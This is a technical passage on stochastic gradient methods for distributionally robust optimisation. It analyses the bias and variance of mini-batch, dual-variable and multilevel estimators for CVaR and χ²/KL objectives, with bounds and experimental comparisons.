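The second step needs only a sort or a one-dimensional search over $m$ numbers, so an iteration takes about as much computation as an ordinary SGD iteration. Levy and colleagues provide the estimator as a PyTorch layer that adds three lines to a training loop. If $m = 1$, the single example gets weight 1 under any uncertainty set, so, as Mehta and colleagues point out, the method is exactly ERM.

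Let $F(w)$ be the true robust objective and $F_m(w)$ the average robust loss over random batches of size $m$. For larger batches, $\mathbb{E}[g] = \nabla F_m(w)$, so SGD with these gradients minimises the surrogate $F_m$ instead of $F$, and the bias of the gradient is $\nabla F_m - \nabla F$. The same problem affects any loss that couples examples, and *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee* (2026) notes that the size of the bias depends on the batch size and on how sensitive the coupling is.

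### What the batches minimise

For CVaR, the surrogate is itself a spectral risk measure, with weights that rise gradually instead of jumping at the edge of the tail. The table shows this for the five losses from the previous section at $\alpha = 0.4$, with batches drawn with replacement.

| Batch size | Average weights on losses 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 | 4 |
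| 2 | 0.040, 0.120, 0.200, 0.280, 0.360 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.004, 0.045, 0.159, 0.325, 0.468 | 6.55 |
| 20 | 0.000, 0.004, 0.104, 0.394, 0.498 | 6.88 |
| True CVaR | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |

With batches of 2, the cap on each weight is above 1, so the larger of the two losses gets all the weight and the method minimises the 2-extremile. With batches of 5, the loss of 3 still gets a weight of 0.159 although it lies outside the true tail, because some batches contain too few larger losses to fill the batch's tail.

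Kawaguchi and Lu proposed essentially the same estimator in *Ordered SGD* (2019). Their method replaces the mean loss of the batch with the mean of its $k$ largest losses, which takes one line of training code. Setting $k = \alpha m$ gives the CVaR estimator, though Levy and colleagues note that Kawaguchi and Lu did not relate their algorithm to CVaR. Because the tail fraction is $k/m$, changing the batch size with $k$ fixed changes the objective. *OrderDP* (2026), which prunes training data during training, also writes its surrogate loss as a spectral risk and bounds the bias of a mini-batch relative to the full data.

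In *FEDERAGE*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) study federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. They apply CVaR to the average losses of whole batches, whereas the estimator above ranks examples within a batch. Large batches bring their objective closer to ERM, while the within-batch estimator is closest to ERM when batches are small. For the classifier in the previous section, with loss 1 on 10% of examples and 0 on the rest, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1 over single examples but only about 0.155 over averages of 100 random examples, because most such averages are close to 0.1.

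### Why the surrogate is too low

The surrogate never exceeds the true objective. For CVaR, this follows from the threshold formula. Write $h_\eta(\ell) = \eta + (\ell - \eta)_+/\alpha$ for the contribution of one loss at threshold $\eta$. Then

$$F_m(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\eta \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m h_\eta(\ell_i)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\eta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m h_\eta(\ell_i)\Big] = F(w).$$

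The left side minimises over the threshold separately for each batch, while the right side uses one threshold for all batches, so the left side cannot be larger. Levy and colleagues prove the inequality for divergence penalties and constraints in the same way, since these objectives are also minima over one or two dual variables. The argument also shows that the surrogate cannot fall as $m$ grows, because a large batch uses one threshold for all the smaller batches inside it.

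The same bias arises when a whole dataset is treated as a sample from a population. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) considers rules for deciding whom to treat and notes that a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$ would cancel the faster convergence that clear-cut treatment effects otherwise allow. To address this, Mandal splits the sample, fitting the dual variables on one part and evaluating the rule on another.

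For the classifier with a 10% error rate, the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1, but the average batch CVaR is lower. In a batch of 10, the tail is a single example, so the batch CVaR is 1 if the batch contains any error and 0 otherwise. Its average is $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.651$. In a batch of 100, the tail is ten examples, and the batch CVaR falls below 1 whenever there are fewer than ten errors. Batches with more than ten errors do not offset this because CVaR cannot exceed 1. The average is 0.881, and for batches of 1,000 it is 0.962. The gap between the average and the true value shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, about threefold for every tenfold increase in the batch size $m$.

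### Bounds on the bias

Levy and colleagues bound the gap $F(w) - F_m(w)$ at every $w$ for losses between 0 and $B$. The table gives their bounds up to constant factors. It also gives their bounds on the gradient's variance, which assume that each loss is $G$-Lipschitz.

| Objective | Gap between $F$ and $F_m$ | Variance of the batch gradient |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | $B \min\{1, 1/\sqrt{\alpha m}\}$ | $G^2/(\alpha m)$ |
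| χ² penalty | $B^2/(\nu m)$ | $G^2(1 + B/\nu)/m$ |
| χ² constraint | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log m / m}$ | no general bound that shrinks with $m$ |

The CVaR bound depends on $\alpha m$ because a batch contains about $\alpha m$ tail examples. This number varies by roughly $\sqrt{\alpha m}$, so a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$ of the batch's tail examples are the wrong ones, and each contributes an error of at most $B$. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives an exact version of the idea that only the tail is informative. It takes an ordinary learning problem with non-negative losses and replaces each example, with probability $1 - \alpha$, by a dummy whose loss is always zero. CVaR on the diluted data equals the average loss on the original data. A CVaR learner therefore needs $1/\alpha$ draws, on average, for each informative one.

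All three bounds on the gap are tight up to constant or logarithmic factors when losses take only two values, as in the classifier example, but the constants are loose even in this case. The CVaR proof gives a bound of $3B/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, which is 0.95 for batches of 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$, while the actual gap in the example is 0.119. Using the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 at the same $\alpha$ requires a batch of 900,000, but about 14,000 is enough in the example.

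The gap is much smaller when losses near the edge of the tail are similar, because swapping one example for another then makes little difference. If the quantile function of the losses is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that losses of neighbouring rank differ only slightly, the gap is at most of order $K/m$ for all of these objectives, whatever the size of the uncertainty set. For CVaR, this condition only needs to hold near the edge of the tail. Losses spread evenly between 0 and 1 satisfy it with $K = 1$, and their gap is exactly $(1-\alpha)/(2(m+1))$ when $\alpha m$ is a whole number. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 0.041 for batches of 10 and 0.0045 for batches of 100, compared with 0.349 and 0.119 for the two-valued losses.

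With a χ² penalty, the gap can shrink as $1/m$ without this condition. If $\nu$ is at least as large as the range of the losses, the variance formula from the previous section holds in every batch. A batch underestimates the variance by a factor of $(m-1)/m$ on average, so

$$F_m(w) = \bar\ell + \Big(1 - \frac1m\Big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{2\nu}.$$

This is the original objective with a shift cost of $\nu m/(m-1)$, so the effective shift cost is 11% too high with batches of 10 and 1.6% too high with batches of 64. At $m = 1$ it is infinite, which gives ERM again. For this objective, the bias of the gradient is also exactly of order $1/m$.

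The KL penalty behaves similarly. Its log-mean-exp formula takes the logarithm of a noisy average, and this logarithm is too low in expectation by about half the average's relative variance. For large batches of $m$ samples, the gap is close to $\nu/(2m)$ times the relative variance of $e^{\ell/\nu}$, which can be very large when $\nu$ is small compared with the losses. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) proves a bound of order $1/m$ for the gradient itself, under a related entropic objective.

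These rates rely on bounded losses or well-behaved quantiles, and squared error is unbounded. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) shows, without assuming bounded losses or Lipschitz gradients, that the gradient of a sample's spectral risk converges to the gradient of the population's spectral risk as the sample grows.

A bound on the gap also limits how much the surrogate can mislead training. Suppose $F - F_m$ lies between 0 and $\delta$ everywhere. If $\hat w$ minimises $F_m$ and $w^\star$ minimises $F$, then

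$$F(\hat w) \le F_m(\hat w) + \delta \le F_m(w^\star) + \delta \le F(w^\star) + \delta .$$

The true objective at the surrogate's minimiser is therefore within $\delta$ of its optimum. The shortfall from the optimum can be far smaller than $\delta$, because a gap between the two objectives that is the same at every $w$ does not affect the gradient.

### Bounds on the variance

The variance of the ERM gradient is at most $G^2/m$. The bound for CVaR is $1/\alpha$ times as large, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ a robust batch of 500 is about as noisy, in the worst case, as an ERM batch of 50.

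To prove the variance bounds, Levy and colleagues redraw one example in the batch and bound the resulting change in the gradient. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance is at most $m/2$ times the average squared change. The gradient changes partly because the example is different and partly because the weights are. Raising a single loss raises that example's weight and cannot raise any other, so the total absolute change in the weights is exactly twice the change in that one weight. The typical size of this change depends on how uneven the weights are, as measured by their χ² divergence from uniform. Under CVaR the divergence is at most of order $1/\alpha$. Under the χ² penalty it is at most $B/\nu$, because the second player can raise the weighted loss by at most $B$ by shifting weight, and the penalty for a larger divergence would exceed $B$.

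A χ² constraint also limits the divergence, but the proof fails because changing one loss can redistribute weight among all the others. Levy and colleagues prove that for every batch size there is a problem in which the variance is at least of order $\rho$. To see how this can happen, suppose about one example in $m$ is an outlier with a large loss, and of the rest, half have loss 0 and half have a tiny positive loss. In the roughly 37% of batches that contain no outlier, the second player uses the whole radius on the tiny difference between the two halves, and at $\rho = 1/8$ the half with the higher losses gets three quarters of the weight. In the remaining batches the outliers use up the radius, and the two halves keep nearly equal weights. If the halves have opposite gradients, the batch gradient jumps between two values. A larger batch does not prevent this if outliers become correspondingly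 rarer. Under a penalty, the tiny difference would barely move the weights, because moving them further would add more to the penalty than to the weighted loss.

Reducing bias can also increase variance. *OrderGrad* (2026), which builds gradient estimators for reinforcement learning from ranked samples, varied the number $k$ of samples ranked together, which is separate from the batch size. A larger $k$ reduced the bias relative to the exact CVaR gradient but raised the variance. The table of surrogate weights suggests that this is because, for a fixed number of samples, the more accurate weighting averages over fewer of them. Ranking 20 samples together puts almost all the weight on the two highest losses, while ranking pairs spreads it over all five.

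Sampling the tail more often is another way to reduce noise. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) draws batches from a reference distribution and corrects the gradient estimate with importance weights. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed reweighting of the data.

### The cost of reaching a given accuracy

The two sets of bounds determine how many gradient evaluations the method needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Let $R$ be the diameter of the region of allowed parameters. For convex losses, SGD needs on the order of $(GR)^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, and the batch must be large enough to keep the gap below about $\varepsilon/2$. In the worst case, the batch size $m$ must be of order $B^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ for CVaR and $B^2/(\nu\varepsilon)$ for the χ² penalty. The total number of gradient evaluations,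 which is the batch size times the number of steps, then grows as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^4)$ for CVaR and $1/(\nu\varepsilon^3)$ for the χ² penalty.

Neither total depends on the size of the training set, whereas a full-batch method needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations. Large batches also have low variance, so an accelerated method can take fewer steps. If the losses are smooth, acceleration reduces the worst-case CVaR total to order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^3)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the quantiles are also well behaved, the total can fall to order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, which Levy and colleagues prove is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Their multilevel estimator, covered in the next section, achieves that rate without the extra conditions.

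### Small batches on large datasets

Levy and colleagues tested the estimator on two image-classification tasks. The first, Digits, combined 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with 600 typed ones. The second used ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For both, they trained a linear classifier on features from a fixed neural network, using logarithmic loss with a ridge penalty, so the problems were convex. The table gives the number of epochs each batch size took to come within 2% of the best training objective found. One epoch is as many gradient evaluations as one pass through the training data requires.

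| Task and objective | $m = 50$ | $m = 500$ | $m = 5{,}000$ | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CVaR, $\alpha = 0.02$ | 189 | 115 | 193 | 1,035 |
| Digits, χ² constraint, $\rho = 1$ | not reached | 74 | 60 | 570 |
| Digits, χ² penalty, $\nu = 0.05$ | 107 | 104 | 131 | 1,680 |
| ImageNet, CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 10 | 9 | 9 | 245 |
| ImageNet, χ² constraint, $\rho = 1$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 160 |
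| ImageNet, χ² penalty, $\nu = 0.4$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 |

The best mini-batch runs needed 9 to 16 times fewer gradient evaluations than the full-batch method on Digits and 27 to 36 times fewer on ImageNet. These figures measure how quickly each method minimises the training objective, not how well it performs on test data.

On ImageNet, the total work barely changed between batches of 50 and 5,000. This fits the variance bounds, since a batch 100 times larger reduces the gradient's variance by a factor of about 100 and allows a proportionally larger step. The best step size for CVaR rose from 0.0005 to 0.05 over that range. Beyond about 5,000, the step size could no longer grow in proportion to the batch size, and batches of 50,000 took between 8 and 22 epochs.

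Levy and colleagues conclude that the bias becomes negligible at batch sizes as small as 10. On ImageNet, batches of 10 reached the 2% target for all three objectives, in 6 to 20 epochs. On Digits, however, they did not reach it within the 300-epoch limit under the χ² penalty, and even batches of 50 did not reach it under the χ² constraint. Very small batches also ran slowly, because they made less use of parallel computation and had more overhead per example. With the χ² penalty on ImageNet, batches of 10 took 850 minutes to reach the target, compared with 380 for the full-batch method and 16.5 for batches of 5,000.

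Small batches work surprisingly well, given that the bounds guarantee almost nothing at these sizes. On Digits at $\alpha = 0.02$, a batch of 50 has one tail example. Levy and colleagues therefore measured the gap between $F$ and $F_m$ directly at the end of training. It was large for small $m$ and shrank as $1/m$ in every case except the χ² constraint on Digits. Despite this gap, the minimisers of the two objectives were close. They suggest the gap may be nearly constant in the parameters, but did not test this.

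The minimisers can also coincide when the gap varies. Suppose a model predicts a single number $w$, 90% of examples have target 0, 10% have target 1, and the loss is $(w - y)^2/2$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the true CVaR is lowest at $w = 1/2$, where both groups have the same loss. For a batch of $m \le 10$ examples, the CVaR estimate is the largest loss in the batch. When $w$ is below 1/2, this is the minority loss if the batch contains at least one minority example, and the probability of that is $p = 1 - 0.9^m$. The surrogate is therefore lowest at $w = p$, or at 1/2 if $p$ is larger. Batches of 1 give the ERM solution of 0.1, batches of 5 give 0.41, and batches of 7 or more give exactly 1/2. With batches of 10, the average gradient at $w = 0$ is still a third too small, but the average gradient has the correct sign on both sides of the kink at $w = 1/2$, so SGD settles there.

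### Why SGD stalls in other tests

Mehta and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their variance-reduced method, Prospect, with SGD. They fitted linear models with squared loss to five regression datasets of between 244 and 7,654 examples. The objectives were CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, the 2-extremile and an exponential spectral risk with $\gamma = 1$, each with a shift cost of 1 in their scaling and a ridge penalty of $\mu = 1/n$. SGD with batches of 64 failed to converge at any learning rate, while Prospect reached a relative error of $10^{-8}$. Relative error here is the remaining gap to the optimum divided by the initial gap.

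At $\alpha = 0.5$, a batch of 64 contains about 32 tail examples, while the batches of 50 that Levy and colleagues used for CVaR contained between one and five, so the batches were not unusually poor. The main difference is the target accuracy. Near the minimum of a smooth objective, the error grows with the square of the distance from the solution. In the earlier example of $F(w) = w^2/2$, a constant bias of 0.01 gives a relative error of $10^{-4}$ if SGD starts at $w = 1$. That error is well within a tolerance of a few per cent but ten thousand times too large for a target of $10^{-8}$.

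Dataset size also affects which method is worthwhile. Computing one exact gradient takes about as much computation as four batches of 64 on the 244-example dataset, but as much as 24,000 batches of 50 on ImageNet. Removing the bias and reaching high accuracy therefore takes little computation on small datasets.

Target accuracy does not explain every failure. On acsincome, which involves predicting US adults' incomes, SGD's relative error on the CVaR objective fell only to $10^{-1}$, which is large by either standard. Mehta and colleagues attribute the stalling to bias, but noise can also stop the error from falling further when the step size is fixed, and smaller steps may not reach the solution within the allotted passes. Levy and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging roughly the last third of their iterates. Neither set of experiments measures how much of SGD's remaining error comes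 from bias and how much from noise.

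## Removing the bias with fresh samples

Mini-batch gradients are biased because the estimator computes a new threshold $\eta$, and hence new worst-case weights, from each batch. SGD can avoid this by learning a single threshold during training. It can also reduce the bias by occasionally drawing a very large batch to correct the gradients from small ones. Both approaches draw fresh random examples at every step, so their guarantees, like those for mini-batches, do not depend on the training set size $n$.

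### Learning the threshold along with the model

SGD can minimise the dual formula for CVaR, the average of $\eta + (\ell_i - \eta)_+/\alpha$, over $w$ and $\eta$ together. With step sizes $s_w$ and $s_\eta$, a random example $i$ gives the updates

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{s_w}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_i > \eta]\,\nabla \ell_i(w), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta - s_\eta\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_i > \eta]\Big),$$

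where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold rises by $9s_\eta$ whenever a loss exceeds it and falls by $s_\eta$ otherwise. These movements cancel on average when one loss in ten exceeds the threshold, which is exactly where CVaR needs it.

The gradients are unbiased but noisy. Once the threshold is right, about nine examples in ten give no gradient for $w$, and the update multiplies the gradients of the rest by ten. If each loss is $G$-Lipschitz, the mean squared length of the gradient is then up to $0.1 \times (10G)^2 = 10G^2$, or $G^2/\alpha$ in general, compared with $G^2$ for ERM. Early in training, the threshold may be so low that every loss exceeds it. The update then multiplies every gradient by ten, and the mean squared length can reach $100G^2$, or $G^2/\alpha^2$ in general.

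A worst-case proof has to allow for any threshold between 0 and the largest possible loss $B$, so it uses the larger figure. After $T$ steps on a convex problem, the error of SGD's averaged iterates is at most of order (gradient size) × (diameter of the region) / $\sqrt T$. The gradient for $w$ has length at most $G/\alpha$ over a region of diameter $R$, and the gradient for $\eta$ is at most $1/\alpha$ over a range of $B$. Therefore

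$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{GR + B}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \approx \frac{(GR)^2 + B^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

steps are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. Each step uses one example, so $T$ is also the total number of gradient evaluations. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the guarantee is about 100 times more expensive than the one for ERM. Levy and colleagues worked out this bound themselves because they could not find it in the literature, although Fan and colleagues had already trained linear classifiers in this way.

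The same method works for the χ² penalty. Its multipliers are at most of order $1 + B/\nu$, so the computation required is proportional to $1/(\nu^2\varepsilon^2)$ when $\nu$ is small.

### The exponential in the KL penalty

For the KL penalty, the dual formula contains an exponential. After shifting the threshold by $\nu$ and calling it $a$, the objective is

$$\min_a \Big\{ a - \nu + \frac{\nu}{n}\sum_i e^{(\ell_i - a)/\nu} \Big\},$$

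and the best $a$ equals the value of the objective. A random example gives the unbiased gradient $e^{(\ell_i - a)/\nu}\,\nabla\ell_i(w)$, but the multiplier has no upper limit. Take the five losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with $\nu = 1$. The best $a$ is 8.39, and the hardest example's multiplier is then 4.98. If training starts with $a$ at the mean loss of 4, that multiplier is $e^6$, or about 403.

With a small $\nu$, the exponential can overflow. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* for optimal transport, where the same exponential appears. In single precision with a coefficient of 0.01, an excess of 0.89 is enough to cause overflow. Mini-batch weights avoid this problem because they are ratios of exponentials, so a program can subtract the largest loss before computing them.

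Their remedy is to replace the exponential with a curve that becomes nearly straight for large losses:

$$\min_a \Big\{ a - \nu + \frac{\nu}{\tau n}\sum_i \log\big(1 + \tau e^{(\ell_i - a)/\nu}\big) \Big\}.$$

The multiplier is now $e^z/(1 + \tau e^z)$, where $z = (\ell_i - a)/\nu$, and it stays below $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the multiplier of 403 in the example falls to 9.8. The new objective's penalty, which Gladin and colleagues call the Safe KL divergence, limits each worst-case weight to $1/(\tau n)$, the same cap as CVaR at tail fraction $\tau$.

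This objective is slightly lower than the original, but the gap does not depend on the batch size. Expanding the logarithm for small $\tau$ shows that, apart from a constant, the gap is about $\nu\tau/2$ times the relative variance of $e^{\ell/\nu}$. For a mini-batch of $m$ examples, the gap is about $\nu/(2m)$ times this variance. Setting $\tau = 0.001$ therefore gives roughly the bias of a batch of 1,000, even if each step uses only ten examples.

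The convergence guarantee bounds the error after $T$ steps by a term of order $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$ plus a term proportional to $\tau$. Balancing the two terms to reach error $\varepsilon$ requires $T$ to grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$, whereas mini-batches need a total of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples when their gap shrinks as $1/m$. The bound is pessimistic because the proof allows the multiplier to be close to $1/\tau$ at every step, while the multipliers average 1 at the best $a$. For now, the evidence for the estimator is mainly experimental.

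Gladin and colleagues compared it with the mini-batch estimator on California housing data, fitting a linear model with squared error to 20,640 examples. They started from the least-squares (ERM) solution and trained for 50 epochs with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 and shift costs of 0.2, 1 and 5. The two estimators performed about equally well with batches of 1,000, and the new one was usually better with smaller batches, as expected from the expansion. Setting $\tau = 0.001$ worked best, while $\tau = 0.1$ left a noticeable gap and $\tau = 10^{-5}$ slowed convergence. But at $\nu = 0.2$, all the methods did about equally well with batches of 10 and 100, and the results could be very noisy. With $\tau = 10^{-5}$ and batches of 10, the final objective averaged 19.2 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6.

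They also predicted personal incomes from American census data, with mostly Californians in the training set and mostly Mississippians in the test set. With batches of 10 and $\tau = 0.1$, the root-mean-square error on the racial group with the largest error was \$74,700, compared with \$75,800 for the mini-batch estimator. Each epoch took 99 seconds instead of 92.

A third comparison illustrates the instability of the raw exponential. Earlier work on a related robust objective had dropped the logarithm, because it does not change which parameters are best, and minimised the average exponential directly. On digit images, SGD with this approach diverged during the first epoch at a step size of 0.001, while the new estimator ran at 0.01. After 85% of the training labels were corrupted, the new estimator's best test accuracy on the hardest class was 7%, compared with 3% for the raw exponential,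 but its best overall accuracy was lower, at 34% compared with 41%.

### Correcting small batches with occasional large ones

Multilevel Monte Carlo keeps the mini-batch weights but gives the gradient the expected value it would have with a much larger batch. Levy and colleagues adapted a version by Blanchet and Glynn. Let $g(S)$ be the mini-batch gradient computed from a set of examples $S$, with the worst-case weights found within $S$. The estimator works as follows:

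1. Fix a smallest batch size $m_0$ and a largest batch size $m = 2^K m_0$.
2. Draw a level $J$ between 1 and $K$. Level $j$ has probability $p_j = 2^{-j}$, except that level $K$ also gets the remaining probability, so $p_K = 2^{-(K-1)}$.
3. Draw $2^J m_0$ random examples and compute the correction $D_J = g(\text{all}) - \frac12\big[g(\text{first half}) + g(\text{second half})\big]$.
4. Return $\hat g = g(\text{first } m_0 \text{ examples}) + D_J/p_J$.

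To find the expected value, write $\bar g_k$ for the average of $g$ over random batches of size $k$. At level $j$, the correction compares a batch of $2^j m_0$ with two batches of half that size, so its average is $\bar g_{2^j m_0} - \bar g_{2^{j-1} m_0}$. Dividing by $p_J$ cancels the probability of drawing that level, and the sum telescopes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \bar g_{m_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big(\bar g_{2^j m_0} - \bar g_{2^{j-1} m_0}\big) = \bar g_m.$$

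The estimator therefore has the same bias as the largest batch, but it uses far fewer examples on average because large batches are rare. With $m_0 = 10$ and $m = 1{,}280$, there are seven levels. Half of the steps use 20 examples, a quarter use 40, and only one in 64 uses all 1,280. Each of the first six levels adds 10 to the average and the last adds $1{,}280/64 = 20$, so a step uses 80 examples on average. The general formula for this average is $m_0(1 + \log_2(m/m_0))$.

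The same construction can also estimate the objective's value. For the classifier that errs on 10% of examples, the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1. Estimates from ordinary batches of 80 average 0.868, whereas the multilevel estimate averages 0.967 with the same number of examples.

The saving comes with extra noise. In the example, one step in 64 multiplies its correction by 64. Large batches agree more closely with their halves, and the mean square of the correction at level $j$ is at most of order $G^2/(\alpha 2^j m_0)$. After division by $p_j$, each level contributes about the same amount to the total, $G^2/(\alpha m_0)$, and Levy and colleagues obtain

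$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 \lesssim G^2\Big(1 + \frac{\log(m/m_0)}{\alpha m_0}\Big).$$

With their constants, the bound at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about $27G^2$ for batch sizes between 10 and 1,280, whereas the squared length of an ordinary mini-batch gradient never exceeds $G^2$.

Making large batches rarer still would keep the average number of samples finite without a maximum batch size, and removing that maximum would eliminate the bias. Blanchet and Glynn's original version works this way, but it relies on corrections whose mean square shrinks as $1/k^2$ with the batch size $k$. For robust gradients the guaranteed rate is only $1/k$, so making large batches rarer would cause the bound on the noise to grow as a power of $m/m_0$. Halving the probability at each level is the only choice that keeps both the average number of samples and this bound nearly independent of $m$.

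### The best possible rate and its practical value

If the smallest batch is of order $\log(m)/\alpha$, the mean squared gradient is of order $G^2$, and SGD needs about $(GR)^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, as for ERM. The largest batch has to be of order $B^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ to make the bias small enough, but the average number of samples per step grows only logarithmically with its size. The total number of samples is then of order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ for CVaR, up to a squared logarithm, and of order $1/(\nu\varepsilon^2)$ for the χ² penalty.

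Levy and colleagues prove that no method that learns about the losses only from random examples can do better by more than logarithmic factors. For CVaR, they use a problem with a single parameter $w$ between $-R$ and $R$. A positive $w$ slightly raises the loss on a rare outcome and lowers it on every other outcome. If the rare outcome has probability $\alpha + \delta$, it makes up the whole tail and the best choice is $w = 0$. If its probability is $\alpha - \delta$, the tail also includes some of the other outcomes and the best choice is $w = R$. Telling these cases apart takes about $\alpha/\delta^2$ examples, and a method that can't tell them apart risks an error of about $GR\delta/\alpha$. Setting that error equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\delta = \alpha\varepsilon/(GR)$, so the method needs about $(GR)^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ examples.

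For the χ² penalty, the argument places a hard optimisation problem in a fraction $\nu/(GR)$ of the examples and makes the rest uninformative, so a method needs $GR/\nu$ draws, on average, to get each useful example. This construction needs many parameters, while the CVaR construction works with a single parameter.

The multilevel method has an optimal rate but may not be the fastest at realistic accuracies. With $B = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the largest batch size is of order 100,000, and the square of its natural logarithm is about 130. The bound for learning the threshold directly has an extra factor of $1/\alpha = 10$ but no logarithm. Both bounds leave out constants, so they do not show which method is faster at this setting.

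In the experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet, the multilevel estimator performed worse than a mini-batch with a well-chosen size and step size. With the χ² penalty and a smallest batch of 10, it did not come within 2% of the best objective on either task. On ImageNet it fell short even after 30 epochs, while mini-batches of 50 to 5,000 needed five epochs to come that close. Noise forced the multilevel method to take small steps, and its best step size on ImageNet was 0.002, compared with 0.1 for batches of 5,000.

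Levy and colleagues explain that the worst case, where the multilevel method has its advantage, did not occur in these tests. The losses were smooth and the mini-batch bias for CVaR shrank quickly, so accelerated mini-batch methods could also reach the optimal rate. The multilevel method had less bias to remove than in the worst case, but it still added noise.

### Why the χ² constraint is harder

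Learning the dual variables by SGD does not work well when a radius $\rho$ replaces the penalty. In the dual formula, $\nu$ is then a second unknown that divides the losses, so the gradients can become very large as $\nu$ approaches zero. According to Levy and colleagues, Namkoong and Duchi found that this method failed to converge in practice.

The multilevel estimator fails under a χ² constraint for a different reason, which is that a rare outlier can make the batch gradient jump. If one half of the largest batch contains an outlier and the other half does not, the correction can be of order $G$ however large the batch is, and the estimator multiplies it by $1/p_K = m/(2m_0)$. In the worst case, the mean squared gradient is of order $(m/m_0)G^2$ and the number of SGD steps grows in proportion to $m/m_0$, so using the largest batch at every step would work as well.

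Levy and colleagues therefore return to the penalised objective, for which the estimator works. If $F_\nu(w)$ is the penalised objective at shift cost $\nu$, the constrained objective is

$$\min_{\nu \ge 0}\, \big\{ F_\nu(w) + \nu\rho \big\}.$$

SGD can learn $\nu$ along with $w$, using multilevel estimates for both gradients. The search only needs to cover values of $\nu$ between $\varepsilon/(2\rho)$ and $B/\rho$. Above $B/\rho$, the penalty already keeps the worst-case weights within the radius, so raising $\nu$ further cannot lower the objective. Raising $\nu$ to $\varepsilon/(2\rho)$ from any smaller value increases the objective by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

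A single run over this range has a guarantee of order $1/\varepsilon^5$, worse than the $1/\varepsilon^4$ for mini-batches, because the smallest $\nu$ determines the noise and the largest determines how far $\nu$ may have to move. The doubling scheme avoids this combination by splitting the range into intervals whose upper end is at most twice the lower end. With $B = \rho = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, eight intervals cover the range from 0.005 to 1. The method runs SGD separately in each interval, estimates the objective at each solution and keeps the best one. The interval with the smallest values of $\nu$ needs the most computation, and the total is of order $\rho/\varepsilon^3$. In practice the right radius is rarely known, so Levy and colleagues suggest tuning $\nu$ on validation data instead, which makes the scheme unnecessary.

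The $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ rate may not be the best possible. Duchi and Namkoong proved a lower bound of order $\rho/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. When the number of parameters $d$ is small, a faster method exists, with computation that grows as $\rho^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Levy and colleagues left the high-dimensional case open in 2020, and Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, still listed $\rho/\varepsilon^3$ as the rate for the multilevel method. The computation their own algorithm needs does not depend on $\rho$ but grows with the size of the training set.

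### Methods that sometimes use the whole dataset

Carmon and Hausler's algorithm repeatedly solves the problem inside a small ball around a reference point. The radius is about $\varepsilon/(2G\log n)$, so no loss can change by more than $\varepsilon/(2\log n)$ between the centre and the edge. At each centre, the algorithm passes through all $n$ examples to compute the worst-case weights. It then samples examples according to those weights and corrects each gradient for the change in the example's weight since the centre. A small KL penalty, which changes the objective by at most $\varepsilon/2$, keeps this correction factor below $e^2$, or about 7.4. The gradients are unbiased for the dual objective with this extra penalty, and the bound on their noise does not depend on the size of the uncertainty set.

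An accelerated outer loop needs about $(GR/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$ balls, ignoring logarithms. With $G = R = 1$, the full passes require $n\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ gradient evaluations and the sampling within balls adds $\varepsilon^{-2}$. For a χ² constraint with $\rho = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this total, still without logarithms, is lower than the doubling scheme's for up to about 46,000 examples. However, the full bound multiplies the $n\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ term by $\log^{11/3}(nGR/\varepsilon)$, which exceeds 40,000 for a million examples at this accuracy.

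Increasing the batch size during training is a simpler way to reach an accurate solution with little computation in the early steps. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega proposed this in 2018, using the mini-batch estimator with batches that grow to the size of the dataset. The bias is largest at the start, when it does least harm, and disappears by the end. Levy and colleagues point out that the proposal did not include a bound on the convergence rate, and its last steps take as much computation as those of a full-batch method.

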